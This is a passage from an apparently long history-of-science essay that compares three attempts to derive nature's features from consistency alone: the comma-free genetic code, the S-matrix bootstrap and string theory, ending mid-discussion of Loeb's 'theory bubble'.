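Once overlapping codes had failed, triplets had to stand side by side, but nothing in the regular backbone of the molecule marks where a triplet begins. The sequence GACCUGCUA can be read as GAC CUG CUA, but a cell that started one base late would read ACC UGC, and one that started two bases late would read CCU GCU. Crick, Griffith and Orgel considered two solutions in *Comma-less Codes* (May 1956). The cell might always start at one end and work along in order. Or some triplets might stand for amino acids and the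 others for nothing, chosen so that only the correct reading made sense. They had no evidence for or against the first solution, so they developed the second. Mathematicians call the result a comma-free code, because the reader can tell where the words divide without punctuation.

Crick, Griffith and Orgel assumed that amino acids could follow one another in any order. Any two meaningful triplets, including two copies of the same one, therefore had to be able to stand side by side without a meaningful triplet appearing across the boundary between them.

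This rules out AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU, leaving sixty triplets. Two copies of AAA make AAAAAA, where the cell could read AAA starting at any of the first four bases.

Triplets with two equal bases, such as AAC, come next. Two copies of AAC make AACAAC, which contains ACA and CAA across the join, so if AAC has a meaning, ACA and CAA must have none. These three triplets have the same letters in the same circular order, and the code can use at most one triplet from each such family. With four choices for the repeated base and three for the other, there are 12 families.

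Triplets with three different bases work the same way. Two copies of ACG in a row, ACGACG, contain CGA and GAC, so only one of those three triplets can have a meaning. Leaving out one base at a time gives four sets of three different bases. Each set has two circular orders, such as ACG and AGC, which makes 8 families.

largest possible number of amino acids = 12 + 8 = 20

This is only an upper limit, because triplets from different families might still clash. With words of two bases, for example, the same reasoning gives a limit of six, but only five are possible. For triplets, Crick and colleagues constructed codes that reach the limit of twenty. One of their rules ranks the bases in any order, for instance A, C, G, U from lowest to highest. A triplet has a meaning if its second base ranks above its first and its third base ranks no higher than its second.

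| Second base | Possible first bases | Possible third bases | Meaningful triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | A, C | 2 |
| G | A, C | A, C, G | 6 |
| U | A, C, G | A, C, G, U | 12 |
| Total | | | 20 |

A reader can check the rule by writing any two of these triplets side by side. A triplet read one base late starts with the second and third bases of the first triplet. The rank does not rise between those two bases, so the shifted triplet breaks the first half of the rule. A triplet read two bases late ends with the first two bases of the second triplet. The rank rises between them, which breaks the second half of the rule.

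According to Wolfram's *Solomon Golomb (1932–2016)*, Delbrück asked around about the problem at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in 1956, and the mathematician Solomon Golomb was among those who took it up. Golomb, Gordon and Welch (1958), in *Comma-Free Codes*, proved that with an alphabet of n letters the largest comma-free set of three-letter words has (n³ − n)/3 members, which for n = 4 is again 20.

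Sources differ on how many codes of twenty triplets satisfy the conditions, but 408 is much better supported than 288. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* gives 288 without showing the count. *Codon Distribution in Error-Detecting Circular Codes* (Fimmel and Strüngmann, 2016) gives 408 from a computer enumeration, and *Equivalence classes of circular codes induced by permutation groups* (Fayazi, Fimmel and Strüngmann, 2021) gives the same number and traces it to work by Golomb and others. The 2016 paper also lists how many of the codes contain each triplet. Every code must contain exactly one triplet from each family, so the three counts in a family should add up to the total. They add up to 408 in every case, as 184 + 112 + 112 for families with two equal bases and 3 × 136 for the others.

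### The appeal of the number

The match with twenty was persuasive because the paper derived the number from four bases, three-letter words and the requirement that a message have only one reading, without adjusting anything to fit. If the paper was right, cells used twenty amino acids because a larger set was mathematically impossible. The requirement of a single reading also explained how cells keep their place in the message. Roth writes that the idea caught on quickly among scientists and shaped thinking about the code for the next few years.

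Crick, Griffith and Orgel were cautious about their comma-free code. Their 1956 note opened with Francis Bacon's warning that axioms reached by argument cannot suffice for new discoveries, and ended by saying that the idea might have some biological importance but "in any case it makes a nice problem". "Codes Without Commas", published in 1957, described the theory's arguments and assumptions as "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in it". They proposed the theory because it gave the magic number, 20, neatly and from reasonable physical assumptions, and they asked for direct experimental support. An outsider would have learned more about the theory's prospects from these caveats than from the three men's reputations.

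The match with twenty was also much weaker evidence than it looked, because theorists knew in advance which number a code should produce and could keep changing the rules until it appeared. Gamow's diamond scheme, which had failed by 1956, had produced twenty by a completely different route. A third proposal, the combination code, ignored the order of the bases within a triplet. It gives four combinations with one kind of base, 12 with two kinds and four with three, for a total of twenty. These schemes contradict one another, so at least two of the three matches had to be coincidences.

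### UUU

Marshall Nirenberg had come to the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda in 1957, directly after finishing his doctorate. He was not part of the Tie Club or the circle around it. With Heinrich Matthaei, a postdoctoral researcher from Germany, he used a cell-free system, an extract of broken cells that can still make protein. The second part of Roth's account, on ChemistryViews, describes the procedure. They ground up the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* with fine aluminium oxide, filtered off the solids, and added an enzyme that destroys DNA. Without DNA, the extract could not make new messenger RNA, the short-lived copy of a gene that directs protein synthesis, and within minutes it stopped making protein.

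At three in the morning on 27 May 1961, Matthaei added poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is uracil, to this idle extract. He also added the amino acid phenylalanine, which carried a radioactive label. If the extract built the phenylalanine into protein, the protein would be radioactive. After about an hour he separated the protein and measured its radioactivity. Control samples without poly-U gave 40 to 60 radioactive decays per minute for each milligram of protein, and the sample with poly-U gave 39,800.

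The only triplet in poly-U is UUU, so UUU stands for phenylalanine. A comma-free code cannot give UUU a meaning, because the triplet is ambiguous when repeated. The refutation did not depend on words having three letters, which was still unproven in May 1961. A word of four or five Us would also be ambiguous when repeated, so a comma-free code of any word length greater than one must exclude words made only of U. Other groups soon found that an RNA made only of A brings in lysine, so AAA, which a comma-free code also forbids, has a meaning too.

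Nirenberg presented the result at the International Congress of Biochemistry in Moscow in August 1961, in a fifteen-minute talk in a small and nearly empty room. Matthew Meselson, an American molecular biologist, heard it and was astonished. He told Crick, and Nirenberg repeated the talk to a full room. Meselson later called the original neglect "dreadful snobbery", saying that people assumed a speaker they didn't know was unlikely to have done important work. The leading theorists had asked for an experimental test of the comma-free code, but most of them missed the first talk that reported one. They quickly accepted the result once they heard it.

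Crick and Brenner predicted that the rest of the code would take a year. It took until 1966, mainly because chemists found it hard to make RNA with a known order of bases. Nirenberg and Gobind Khorana, an Indian-American chemist, led the groups that did most of the work. In the code they established, 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids, and most amino acids have more than one triplet.

### Adaptors, phages and messengers

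The theory of the code failed, but the same circle produced some of the best biology of the period. Early in 1955 Crick sent the Tie Club a note that criticised Gamow's model and proposed an alternative, which Brenner named the adaptor hypothesis. Crick suggested that a special enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which recognises the right place on the template by pairing with its bases, so the amino acid never touches the template. Cells build proteins in essentially this way, and biologists now call the adaptors transfer RNA.

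Crick's adaptor hypothesis correctly predicted the mechanism, but it had little to do with the discovery of the enzymes and transfer RNA. Fry shows that Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik, biochemists at Harvard, found both by taking the machinery of protein synthesis apart step by step, without knowing of Crick's idea. Watson's reaction to Crick's note had been "Dislike adapters". Brenner recalled 58 years later that biochemists at a London meeting dismissed the proposal because, if there were twenty such enzymes, they would already have found them. Even Crick did not at first recognise transfer RNA as his adaptor, because it was larger than he had expected.

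The note also discussed degenerate codes, in which several triplets can stand for the same amino acid. The National Library of Medicine credits Crick with introducing the concept, but Fry reports that Crick praised Gamow for raising it. The diamond code had already sorted 64 arrangements into twenty groups. In 1955 Crick allowed that there might be more than one adaptor for an amino acid and that the number 20 "may be simply an accident". Degeneracy was the right idea, but a year later he and his co-authors set it aside for a scheme that explained the number 20 and gave each amino acid exactly one triplet.

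Crick and Brenner were also experimenters. In 1961, with two colleagues, they studied mutants of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The mutants appeared to have gained or lost a single base in one gene. One or two extra bases disabled the gene completely, but three in suitable places restored some of its activity. The natural explanation is that the cell reads the gene in threes from a fixed starting point. One extra base puts everything after it out of step, and a third brings the reading back into step. Crick reported in his Nobel lecture, *On the Genetic Code* (1963), that six extra bases also worked, while four or five did not.

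The result was hard to reconcile with a comma-free code. Between the first and third extra bases the cell must read shifted triplets, which would all be meaningless in such a code, yet the gene still partly worked. Crick concluded that few triplets are meaningless, whereas a comma-free code needs 44 meaningless triplets. The fixed starting point also meant that the solution he, Griffith and Orgel had passed over in 1956 was correct. *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* recounts that teams led by two of the club's members, Brenner and Watson, also isolated messenger RNA that year.

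In the 1993 interview, Crick called the attempt to solve the code as an abstract problem "a complete failure". He thought it had concentrated people's minds and made them think of experiments, but nobody had found a way to deduce the code from first principles, even after seeing the answer. He had suggested a reason in his Nobel lecture: the grouping of triplets might be the result of a series of accidents early in evolution. American Scientist's *Ode to the Code* notes that people have always resisted this view, and that some microbes and parts of cells use slightly different codes, so natural selection may have improved the code over time. Either way, the details depend on history, so more talent would not have made it possible to deduce them from four letters and twenty amino acids. The approach at least took little effort, since it occupied a few people part-time over about seven years.

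The most lasting by-product of the work on comma-free codes is mathematical. Golomb and colleagues pointed out that such codes could be useful in communications when a receiver is likely to pick up only fragments of a message, and Fayazi and colleagues list decades of later papers on these and related codes. Some researchers have brought the idea back to biology in a weaker form. In 1996 Didier Arquès and Christian Michel reported a set of twenty triplets that appear preferentially in the correct reading position in genes. The set is a circular code, which reveals a misreading after a few triplets rather than immediately. This statistical pattern does not by itself show that cells use the code to stay in the correct reading position.

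## The S-matrix bootstrap in particle physics, 1959–1974

The comma-free code was an attempt to derive the number twenty from a requirement of consistency. In the same years, a much larger group of physicists hoped to derive the properties of hadrons in a similar way. Hadrons are the particles subject to the strong force, which binds protons and neutrons into atomic nuclei. Geoffrey Chew, a theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, conjectured that only one set of hadrons is possible without contradiction. If he was right, theorists could in principle calculate the masses and interactions of hadrons instead of measuring them.

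### The trouble with fields

Quantum field theory treats particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. By 1950 it described electricity and magnetism very accurately. Theorists calculated each answer as a series of corrections, and the first few were enough because each further correction carried another factor of about 1/137. The corresponding number for the strong force is larger than one, so the corrections grow and the series is useless.

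Physicists also did not know which fields to use. Gross (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Asymptotic Freedom*, recalls that when he was a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1960s, accelerators produced surprises every few months, and none of the new hadrons looked more basic than the rest. They might all have been made of smaller constituents, but even the most violent collisions had never knocked one loose.

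In the Soviet Union, Lev Landau had a different objection. He and his colleagues had calculated that in a field theory of point particles, the vacuum screens a charge so completely that no interaction remains. This problem appears only at enormous energies for electricity, but it would be immediate for the strong force. Landau wrote in 1959 that the method was "dead and must be buried".

The Americans had dropped field theory mainly because they could not calculate with it, and Landau because he thought it inconsistent. To an observer in 1960, these would have looked like independent judgments by very able people. Both were wrong, since the theory that now describes the strong force is a field theory.

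### Chew's conditions

The S-matrix is the table of probability amplitudes linking the particles that enter a collision to those that leave it. An amplitude is a complex number, and the square of its size gives a probability. Chew wanted to work with this table alone and ignore whatever happens during the collision, as Werner Heisenberg had proposed in 1943. He imposed three general conditions on it:

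- Relativity: observers moving at different constant speeds must agree on the probabilities.
- Unitarity: the probabilities of all possible outcomes of a collision must add up to one.
- Analyticity: an amplitude must vary smoothly with energy, even when a theorist lets the energy take complex values, except at certain points with a physical meaning.

Analyticity is the least familiar of these. Van Leeuwen (2024), in *From S-matrix theory to strings*, explains that physicists justified it by causality, the rule that no effect comes before its cause. It is powerful because the values of an analytic function in one region determine its values elsewhere. The amplitude is smooth except at certain points, including poles, where it becomes infinite. Chew associated each pole with a particle, so that the pole's position gives the particle's mass and the pole's strength measures how strongly the particle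 interacts.

He also used crossing, a rule from field theory that a single function describes both a collision and the related collisions in which an outgoing antiparticle replaces an incoming particle.

Chew added to these conditions what he called nuclear democracy, the idea that no hadron is more elementary than any other. In Web of Stories' *The bootstrap theory*, Murray Gell-Mann, who contributed to both S-matrix theory and the rival quark theory, explains that the theory requires the same list of hadrons to supply the colliding particles, the particles whose exchange produces the forces, and the bound states those forces create. In his 1964 article *Elementary Particles?*, Chew said he hoped that the theory would have no free parameters and that the hadrons found in nature would be the only consistent set.

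### The rho meson

Chew and Stanley Mandelstam, a theorist he had brought to Berkeley, found the first example while studying collisions between pions, the lightest hadrons. In their equations, two pions could join briefly into a heavier particle, and the exchange of that same particle would supply the force that joined them. Chew called this a bootstrap at a conference in Kiev in 1959, as he recalled in a conversation published in Capra's *Bootstrap Physics* (1984). At the time, nobody had observed such a particle.

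Experimenters found the rho meson in 1961. Carmony (1961), in *The Pion-Pion Cross Section by the Chew-Low Method*, reported a mass of 730 MeV (million electronvolts, an energy unit also used for mass) and a width of 150 MeV. The width is the spread in the particle's mass, and a larger width means the particle decays sooner.

Zachariasen (1961), in *Self-Consistent Calculation of the Mass and Width...*, turned the idea into numbers with a calculation he described as "very simple-minded and trivial". Calculations of this type have four steps:

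1. Suppose that two pions exchange a rho with a certain mass and a certain strength of coupling to pions. These two numbers determine an attractive force.
2. Put the force into the equations for unitarity and analyticity, ignoring every outcome of the collision except two pions.
3. If the force is strong enough, the pions form a short-lived state with one unit of spin. Read off its mass and coupling.
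4. By crossing, this state and the exchanged rho are the same particle, so require the numbers that come out to equal the numbers that went in.

This gives two equations for two unknowns. But the force produced by exchanging a particle with spin grows too strong at high energy, so the theorist has to cut it off somewhere, and the cutoff is a third unknown. In *Self-Consistent Calculation of the ρ-Meson Regge Pole*, Bander and Shaw (1964) adjusted the cutoff until the calculated mass matched the assumed mass, which left the width as the main test.

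| | Mass of the rho | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by Carmony | 730 MeV | 150 MeV |
| Put into the calculation by Bander and Shaw | about 730 MeV | 110 MeV |
| Produced by the calculation | about 730 MeV, by adjustment | 3 to 6 times the input, or 330 to 660 MeV |

They tried several other masses and couplings and reported finding no self-consistent solution. Van Leeuwen says the output of rho calculations agreed with the measured input, but this overstates the agreement, because Bander and Shaw noted that the usual rho calculations also gave too large a width.

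Bander and Shaw blamed the collision outcomes they had ignored, especially the production of a pion and an omega, another meson. Zachariasen and Zemach (1962), in *Pion resonances*, had included this outcome and obtained a mass and width for the rho "in fair agreement with experiment", along with a width for the omega. They used the measured masses of the pion and the omega. Any such calculation needs one measured mass to set the scale, so they got three results from one extra input. A true bootstrap would also have had to produce the omega's mass, which would have meant including still more particles.

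### Berkeley and beyond

In the late 1950s about forty physicists, half of them American, were applying analyticity and unitarity to the strong force. Most treated this as a practical supplement to field theory. Chew openly broke with field theory in a talk at La Jolla, California, in 1961. Arthur Wightman, who was working on the foundations of field theory at Princeton, responded with a sign on his office door that read "Closed by order of G. F. Chew."

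Throughout the 1960s Chew supervised about ten graduate students at a time, and Mandelstam advised a few more. John Schwarz, one of Chew's students, writes in the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Geoffrey Foucar Chew* that a significant fraction of the world's particle theorists joined the effort. Tan (2022) recalls in *The Pomeron* that students often could not find a seat at the group's seminars and discussed the bootstrap almost daily. *Explorations in the Space of S-Matrices* (2022) names two other schools, one under Landau and one under John Polkinghorne in Cambridge. On the American East Coast, Marvin Goldberger said he was happy to discard field theory and found the S-matrix by far the more attractive approach.

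The physicists who took up S-matrix theory had good reasons to be interested. Accelerators were producing far more data than anyone could explain, and the theory dealt directly with the quantities that experimenters measured. Chew was an encouraging adviser who wrote textbooks for people with no training in field theory and urged them to join in. But many of the younger recruits had little chance to choose anything else. According to Gross, a generation of theorists came out of Berkeley ignorant of field theory, while Landau's influence kept a generation of Soviet physicists from working on it. The number of these recruits is therefore little evidence that the approach was promising, beyond the judgement of the few people who trained them.

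Not everyone who used the methods believed the conjecture. Van Leeuwen finds that a large share of S-matrix theorists expected their results to follow eventually from field theory. Mandelstam never endorsed the bootstrap, although Chew used the word in one of their joint papers. Gell-Mann liked the idea that no hadron is more fundamental than another but saw no reason to give up field theory. An outsider counting S-matrix theorists in 1965 would have greatly overestimated support for Chew's claim that the hadrons are unique.

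### Regge poles and the Chew–Frautschi plot

The approach had its greatest success with an idea from the physicist Tullio Regge, who treated spin as a continuous variable even though it comes only in whole or half units. The spin of a Regge pole changes with energy, and a particle appears whenever the spin reaches an allowed value. A single pole can therefore account for a whole family of particles.

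Chew and Steven Frautschi plotted the spins of hadrons against the squares of their masses and found that the members of a family lie close to a straight line:

spin = intercept + slope × mass²

The slope is about 1 for nearly every family when masses are in GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV). For the rho's family, some physicists in the early 1960s put the intercept at about 0.5. The line then reaches spin 1 at a squared mass of 0.5, or a mass of 0.71 GeV, close to the measured 0.73. The same lines, extended to negative squared mass, describe how the rates of glancing collisions change at high energy.

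The proton also fell on a line with heavier particles. Chew told Capra that seeing this "tends to dissolve prejudices", since physicists had long assumed that the proton was fundamental. The plot was good evidence that the proton is not fundamental, but it gave no reason to think that the set of hadrons is unique. Physicists had to take the lines' slopes and intercepts from experiment. When Bander and Shaw tried to calculate the rho's intercept, they got more than 0.9, which agreed with some determinations but not with those near 0.5.

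Regge theory also influenced which experiments physicists did. Gross writes that theorists and experimenters reinforced each other's belief that glancing collisions were the key to understanding the strong force, and so neglected the rarer, harder collisions that probe a hadron's interior. The concentration of talent made it less likely that anyone would collect the evidence against the approach.

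### Defeat by quantum chromodynamics

The equations became unmanageable as theorists tried to include more processes. At higher energies a collision can create extra particles, and unitarity then links the amplitude for two outgoing particles to those for three, four and so on. Chew was disappointed with his 1966 book on the S-matrix because he could not extend it beyond pairs of particles. "We did not know how to discuss anything higher -- and we still don't!" he said in 1983. He also had to assume electric charge and other conserved quantities because he could not derive them.

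Gross, who wrote his thesis under Chew, dated his disillusionment to a 1966 conference in Berkeley. Francis Low, an earlier collaborator of Chew's, said there that a successful bootstrap shows only that the observed particles are consistent with one another, and does not explain why they exist. Chew could have answered this objection by proving that no other set of particles was possible, but he had no such proof.

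In the late 1960s, experimenters at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) fired electrons at protons with enough energy to probe inside them. The electrons scattered as if from tiny points. Gross and Curtis Callan had worked out how to determine the spin of such points from the data, and it turned out to be one half. This matched the spin that Gell-Mann and George Zweig had assumed for quarks, the particles they had proposed as constituents of hadrons. But the quarks seemed to move almost freely inside the proton, and nobody could pull one out.

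In late 1972 Gross decided to prove that no field theory could explain this. He planned to show first that the force would have to weaken at short distances, a property now called asymptotic freedom, and then that no field theory has this property. By the spring of 1973 he had ruled out every type except non-Abelian gauge theories, in which the particles that carry the force are themselves charged. Gross and his student Frank Wilczek, and separately David Politzer, worked out this last case and found that these theories do have asymptotic freedom. At one point a sign error had given Gross the answer he expected, but he caught it while writing up the results.

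An ordinary vacuum screens a charge, so the charge looks stronger from close by. Charged force carriers have the opposite effect, so Landau had been wrong to think screening was unavoidable. Two Soviet physicists, V. S. Vanyashin and M. V. Terentev, had found the correct sign of this effect in 1964 but dismissed their result as absurd.

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the resulting theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them, also undermined the claim of uniqueness. QCD has three kinds of charge, called colours. Gross points out that a theory with a different number of colours would also satisfy Chew's conditions, provided it did not have too many kinds of quark. There are infinitely many such theories, so physicists cannot deduce from consistency alone which hadrons exist.

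### Chew's defence

Chew (1970), in *Quark or Bootstrap*, argued that no single experiment or calculation would settle the matter. He even saw support for the bootstrap in theorists' failure to construct a model that met all three conditions, since they would be expected to fail if the only S-matrix that meets them is nature's own, which is too complicated for anyone to write down. But they would also fail if many solutions existed and all were hard to find. He did, however, write that it would be "a crushing disappointment" if in 1980 a few arbitrary entities could explain all of hadron physics. By 1980 most particle physicists believed that quarks and gluons explained it.

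Chew had not changed his mind when he spoke to Capra in July 1983. He said the difficulties of the 1960s came from "just lack of imagination" and called QCD "fundamentally wrong". He complained that physicists had put the three colours and the properties of quarks into QCD because experiments required them. This is true, and a theory that derived them would explain more, but it is not evidence that QCD is wrong. Chew thought his new topological bootstrap did explain the colours. It also implied about 18,000 elementary hadrons, most of them probably too heavy for the accelerators of the day to produce, and he admitted that its rules were not yet in a form other physicists could apply.

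### Strings and the modern bootstrap

The S-matrix bootstrap was unproductive by the standard of its own goal, but it had an important by-product, string theory. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found a simple formula that met many of the requirements for collisions between hadrons. Theorists extended it into "dual models", then realised that these describe tiny vibrating strings. The models also failed as a theory of hadrons, because strings scatter too softly to explain the SLAC results and the models require massless particles that do not exist among hadrons. In 1974 Schwarz and Joël Scherk proposed that one of these massless particles was the carrier of gravity, which gave string theory a new purpose.

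Schwarz argues in his memorial that Chew had found the right principles and that his only "mistake" was to apply them to hadrons instead of to all particles and forces. But the approach was meant to explain hadrons, and Chew never worked on string theory. Physicists use other by-products of the programme daily. 4gravitons' *Those Wacky 60’s Physicists* observes that much of the programme's lasting influence has been on how physicists understand field-theory calculations, which Chew had hoped to replace.

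Physicists have since revived the bootstrap with a more modest aim. *Physics of the Analytic S-Matrix* (2023) explains that they now look for special corners in the space of possible theories rather than for a unique theory. They use computers to find the largest or smallest value that some quantity can take among the amplitudes that satisfy the general conditions. The method first succeeded with conformal field theories, which look the same at every scale.

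It has produced some striking results for hadrons. *Bootstrapping Pion Form Factors at Large $N$* (2026) reports that an earlier search assumed only the ratio of the masses of the two lightest particles exchanged between pions, and found an extreme solution with a line of particles very like the real ones. But the paper calls the general conditions "completely blind" to the workings of the underlying theory, and adds information from QCD to compensate.

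A related method, the gauge theory bootstrap, comes closest to completing the old rho calculation. *Discrete Basis Parameterization for the Gauge Theory Bootstrap* (2025) develops its numerical methods. *Gauge Theory Bootstrap with varying $N_c$* (Cordoba, He and colleagues, 2026) combines Chew's conditions with the known behaviour of low-energy pions and with QCD's predictions above about 2 GeV, where asymptotic freedom makes them calculable. The rho then appears at energies in between without being assumed, and for three colours the method agrees well with experiment.

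So Chew was right that these conditions reveal a great deal about hadrons, and the theorists of the 1960s had good reason to spend years on them. But the revival does not vindicate his goal, because the calculation depends on the field theory he wanted to do without. Cordoba and colleagues also repeat the calculation with up to 12 colours. As the number of colours increases, the rho's mass hardly changes and its width shrinks, as theorists expected from QCD. Each number of colours gives a different S-matrix that satisfies the general conditions, which contradicts Chew's conjecture that only one S-matrix could.

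## String theory as a unified theory since 1984

In 1974 John Schwarz and Joël Scherk suggested that string theory, which had failed as a theory of hadrons, might describe gravity, but few physicists paid attention. Ten years later Schwarz and Michael Green published a calculation that soon made string theory the most popular approach to a unified theory of matter and forces. Its supporters hoped to extend Chew's aim for hadrons to all of physics and derive the properties of the known particles from consistency alone. They have not managed this so far, and physicists disagree about whether four decades of work have brought the goal closer.

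### Strings in ten dimensions

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, works very well for planets and galaxies. But when theorists combine it with quantum mechanics to calculate what happens in collisions at extremely high energies, they get infinite answers. String theorists avoid the infinities by replacing point particles with vibrating strings, which are about a billion billion times smaller than a proton according to Caltech's *String Theory Emerges from "Almost Nothing"*. A string appears as a different particle depending on how it vibrates. An open string can appear as a photon, the particle of light, and a closed loop can appear as a graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity.

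Schwarz told Caltech that he and Scherk, like all particle physicists of the time, had no prior interest in gravity. The theory turned out to include gravity although nobody had designed it to, which is one of the better reasons for taking it seriously.

The equations are consistent only in ten dimensions, six more than the three of space and one of time that people experience. String theorists suppose that the other six are curled up too tightly to notice, and that their shape determines which particles exist. The theory also relies on supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by half a unit.

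### The 1984 calculation

The weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, acts only on left-handed particles. Theories with this kind of handedness are prone to anomalies, quantum effects that break a symmetry the theory needs. If the anomalies do not cancel, the probabilities of all possible outcomes no longer add up to one. In the early 1980s many theorists expected anomalies to rule out any string theory with realistic forces. Green and Schwarz showed that the anomalies can cancel exactly if the ten-dimensional theory has 496 kinds of force-carrying particle, arranged in the right way. The count follows from the symmetry group of the forces, and two groups of interest have the right size:

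SO(32): 32 × 31 / 2 = 496

E8 × E8: 248 + 248 = 496

David Gross, whose work on QCD had helped to defeat Chew's bootstrap, built a new string theory based on the second group with three Princeton colleagues within months. In 1985 Philip Candelas, Gary Horowitz, Andrew Strominger and Edward Witten worked out how its extra dimensions could curl up to leave particles like the known ones. Matter particles come in three families of increasing mass, and in this scheme

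number of families = |Euler number| / 2

where the Euler number is a whole number that depends on the holes in the curled-up shape. A shape with an Euler number of 6 or −6 would explain why there are three families. Some theorists predicted that they would soon find the right shape and calculate the electron's mass from it.

Theorists had good reasons for joining. Quantum field theory had explained the other forces so well that experiments offered few new puzzles, while gravity remained unsolved. Able theorists could also check the cancellation themselves rather than rely on the enthusiasm of Witten or anyone else. The calculation showed that the theory was consistent, but it gave very little indication of whether the theory would yield the electron's mass. *Unstrung* (Holt, 2006), a *New Yorker* essay, captures the optimists' mood by opening with physicists on the verge of a final theory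 short enough to print on a T-shirt.

### Counting string theorists

Two critics of string theory published the best-known figures on how much talent it attracted. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, reported in his 2006 book *Not Even Wrong* that the number of papers on superstrings rose from 16 in 1983 to 639 in 1986. In *The Trouble with Physics*, published the same year, the theoretical physicist Lee Smolin counted 22 tenured particle physicists at Berkeley, Caltech, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford who had received their doctorates after 1981. Twenty of them had made their reputations in string theory or related approaches. String theorists had also won eight of the nine MacArthur fellowships (large grants for exceptional promise) awarded to particle physicists.

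These figures leave little doubt that string theory attracted many of the most highly regarded young theorists, but they are less useful for measuring how many. Smolin's hiring count covers 22 people in six departments chosen for their prestige, and "related approaches" is a loose category. A count of papers does not show how many people wrote them or how able those people were.

Grant records are no better for counting string theorists, because many grants support a whole particle theory group, and a proposal may mention strings when its principal investigator works on something else. The term "string theorist" has also become vaguer, since many people whom colleagues call string theorists now work on quantum field theory or black holes without using strings. Nobody seems to have made a consistent count from 1984 to the present.

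### A theory with too many solutions

By 1985 physicists had found five consistent string theories in ten dimensions, but they had hoped for only one. In 1995 Witten argued that all five are limits of a single underlying theory, now called M-theory. Most string theorists accept this, although nobody has written down M-theory's complete equations.

Even if the theory is unique, its solutions are not. A vacuum, in this context, is a stable way for the extra dimensions to curl up, and each vacuum has its own particles and forces. Around 2000 theorists realised how many there might be. A curled-up shape can have hundreds of holes, and fields similar to magnetic fields can thread each hole in whole-number amounts. With 500 holes and ten possible amounts for each,

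number of vacua ≈ 10⁵⁰⁰

Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, also uses this figure, which is a rough estimate. The difficulty does not depend on the exact number. If physicists had measured the constants of nature to a total of 100 digits, and the vacua were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10⁴⁰⁰ vacua would still match every measurement. Theorists have built vacua with roughly the right kinds of particles, but they have not derived the particles' measured masses from any of them.

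Some string theorists responded by giving up the original aim. They suggested that many universes exist, each with a different vacuum, and that people observe a vacuum in which life is possible. The electron's mass would then be partly an accident, much as Crick concluded about the genetic code. Other defenders point out that general relativity also has endless solutions and that nobody counts this against it. The comparison is partly fair, but general relativity's supporters never promised to derive the solar system from it. The large number of vacua also weakens Kragh's contrast between the adjustable vortex atom and string theory, which he considered remarkably inflexible in 2002.

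### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists hoped that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began colliding protons near Geneva in 2009, would produce supersymmetric partners of the known particles. *Searches for Supersymmetry with the ATLAS and CMS experiments* (Ohm, 2026) explains that supersymmetry was attractive because it could explain why the Higgs boson is so light without finely tuned constants, help to unify the forces, and supply the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. The argument about the Higgs boson works best if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs itself, which would put them within the collider's reach.

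Neither of the LHC's two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, has found any supersymmetric partner particles. *Electroweakino and slepton search summary in ATLAS* (Yuan, 2025) reports that the mass limits for partners that feel the strong force now exceed about 2 TeV (2,000 GeV), roughly 16 times the mass of the Higgs boson. These limits depend on assumptions about how the partners decay, and they are much weaker for partners that do not feel the strong force. The ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS surpasses LEP limits in search for compressed higgsinos* describes searches for charginos only slightly heavier than the lightest partner. Their decays release so little visible energy that the searches could exclude only masses below 126 GeV across the range they targeted, about the mass of the Higgs boson.

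The search continues. In April, Pacey (2026) reported in *ATLAS & CMS* that the two collaborations were still finishing their analysis of the second run and had only begun analyzing the third, which accounts for most of the data.

String theory does not determine the masses of the supersymmetric partner particles, so they could be far too heavy for any collider to produce. The null results therefore count strongly against the versions of supersymmetry that physicists had found most attractive, but only weakly against string theory. Still, if finding a partner would have made string theory more likely to be right, as many physicists would have concluded, then a thorough search that finds none must make it less likely.

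### The lack of a decisive test

Strings should become visible at about 10¹⁵ times the energy of an LHC collision. A direct test would need a collider the size of a galaxy, according to Caltech. In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) point out that string theory makes a sharp prediction, a particular series of heavy spinning particles, but they accept that experiments will not settle the matter in the foreseeable future, or perhaps ever.

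String theorists have looked for indirect tests. *String Theory: The Fightback* (Woit, 2007) discusses several that *New Scientist* had just reported. One involved cosmic superstrings, strings stretched to astronomical length that might produce detectable gravitational waves. In 2004 Joseph Polchinski had suggested that the LIGO detector might see them within a year or two. By 2007 he was talking about detecting them through pulsar observations in five to ten years. Woit objected that theorists can construct models with many cosmic superstrings, too few to detect, or just enough for the next generation of instruments. Detecting them would have been impressive evidence for strings, but failing to detect them would have ruled out only some of the models. Brian Greene, a string theorist and Woit's colleague at Columbia, told *New Scientist* that he knew of no test whose failure would prove the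 theory wrong, and called this "a real headache".

### The theory bubble

Smolin and Woit argued that string theory's dominance had social causes as well as scientific ones. Smolin described a community with tremendous self-confidence, little interest in outsiders' ideas and a habit of reading evidence optimistically. He thought that staying out of the field was close to career suicide for a young theorist. Woit put more blame on people at the top of the academic hierarchy, whom he accused of overselling the theory to the public.

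In *Rating Growth of Scientific Knowledge and Risk from Theory Bubbles* (Loeb, 2011), the Harvard astronomer Abraham Loeb borrowed the term "bubble" from finance. He described a theory bubble as a long stagnation in which many talented physicists invest their time in ideas that may have little value for describing nature. String theory was his main example. Many of the senior physicists who seem best placed to give a warning have invested in the same ideas. Loeb compared them to the rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking fees from the companies that issued those securities.

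He proposed that graduate students run a website to rate research fields. It would describe each field by five numbers: the quality of its theory on a scale from 0 to 1, its spending on experiments, its research grants, its publications and its faculty jobs. In his simplest model,

rate of change of v = M × v

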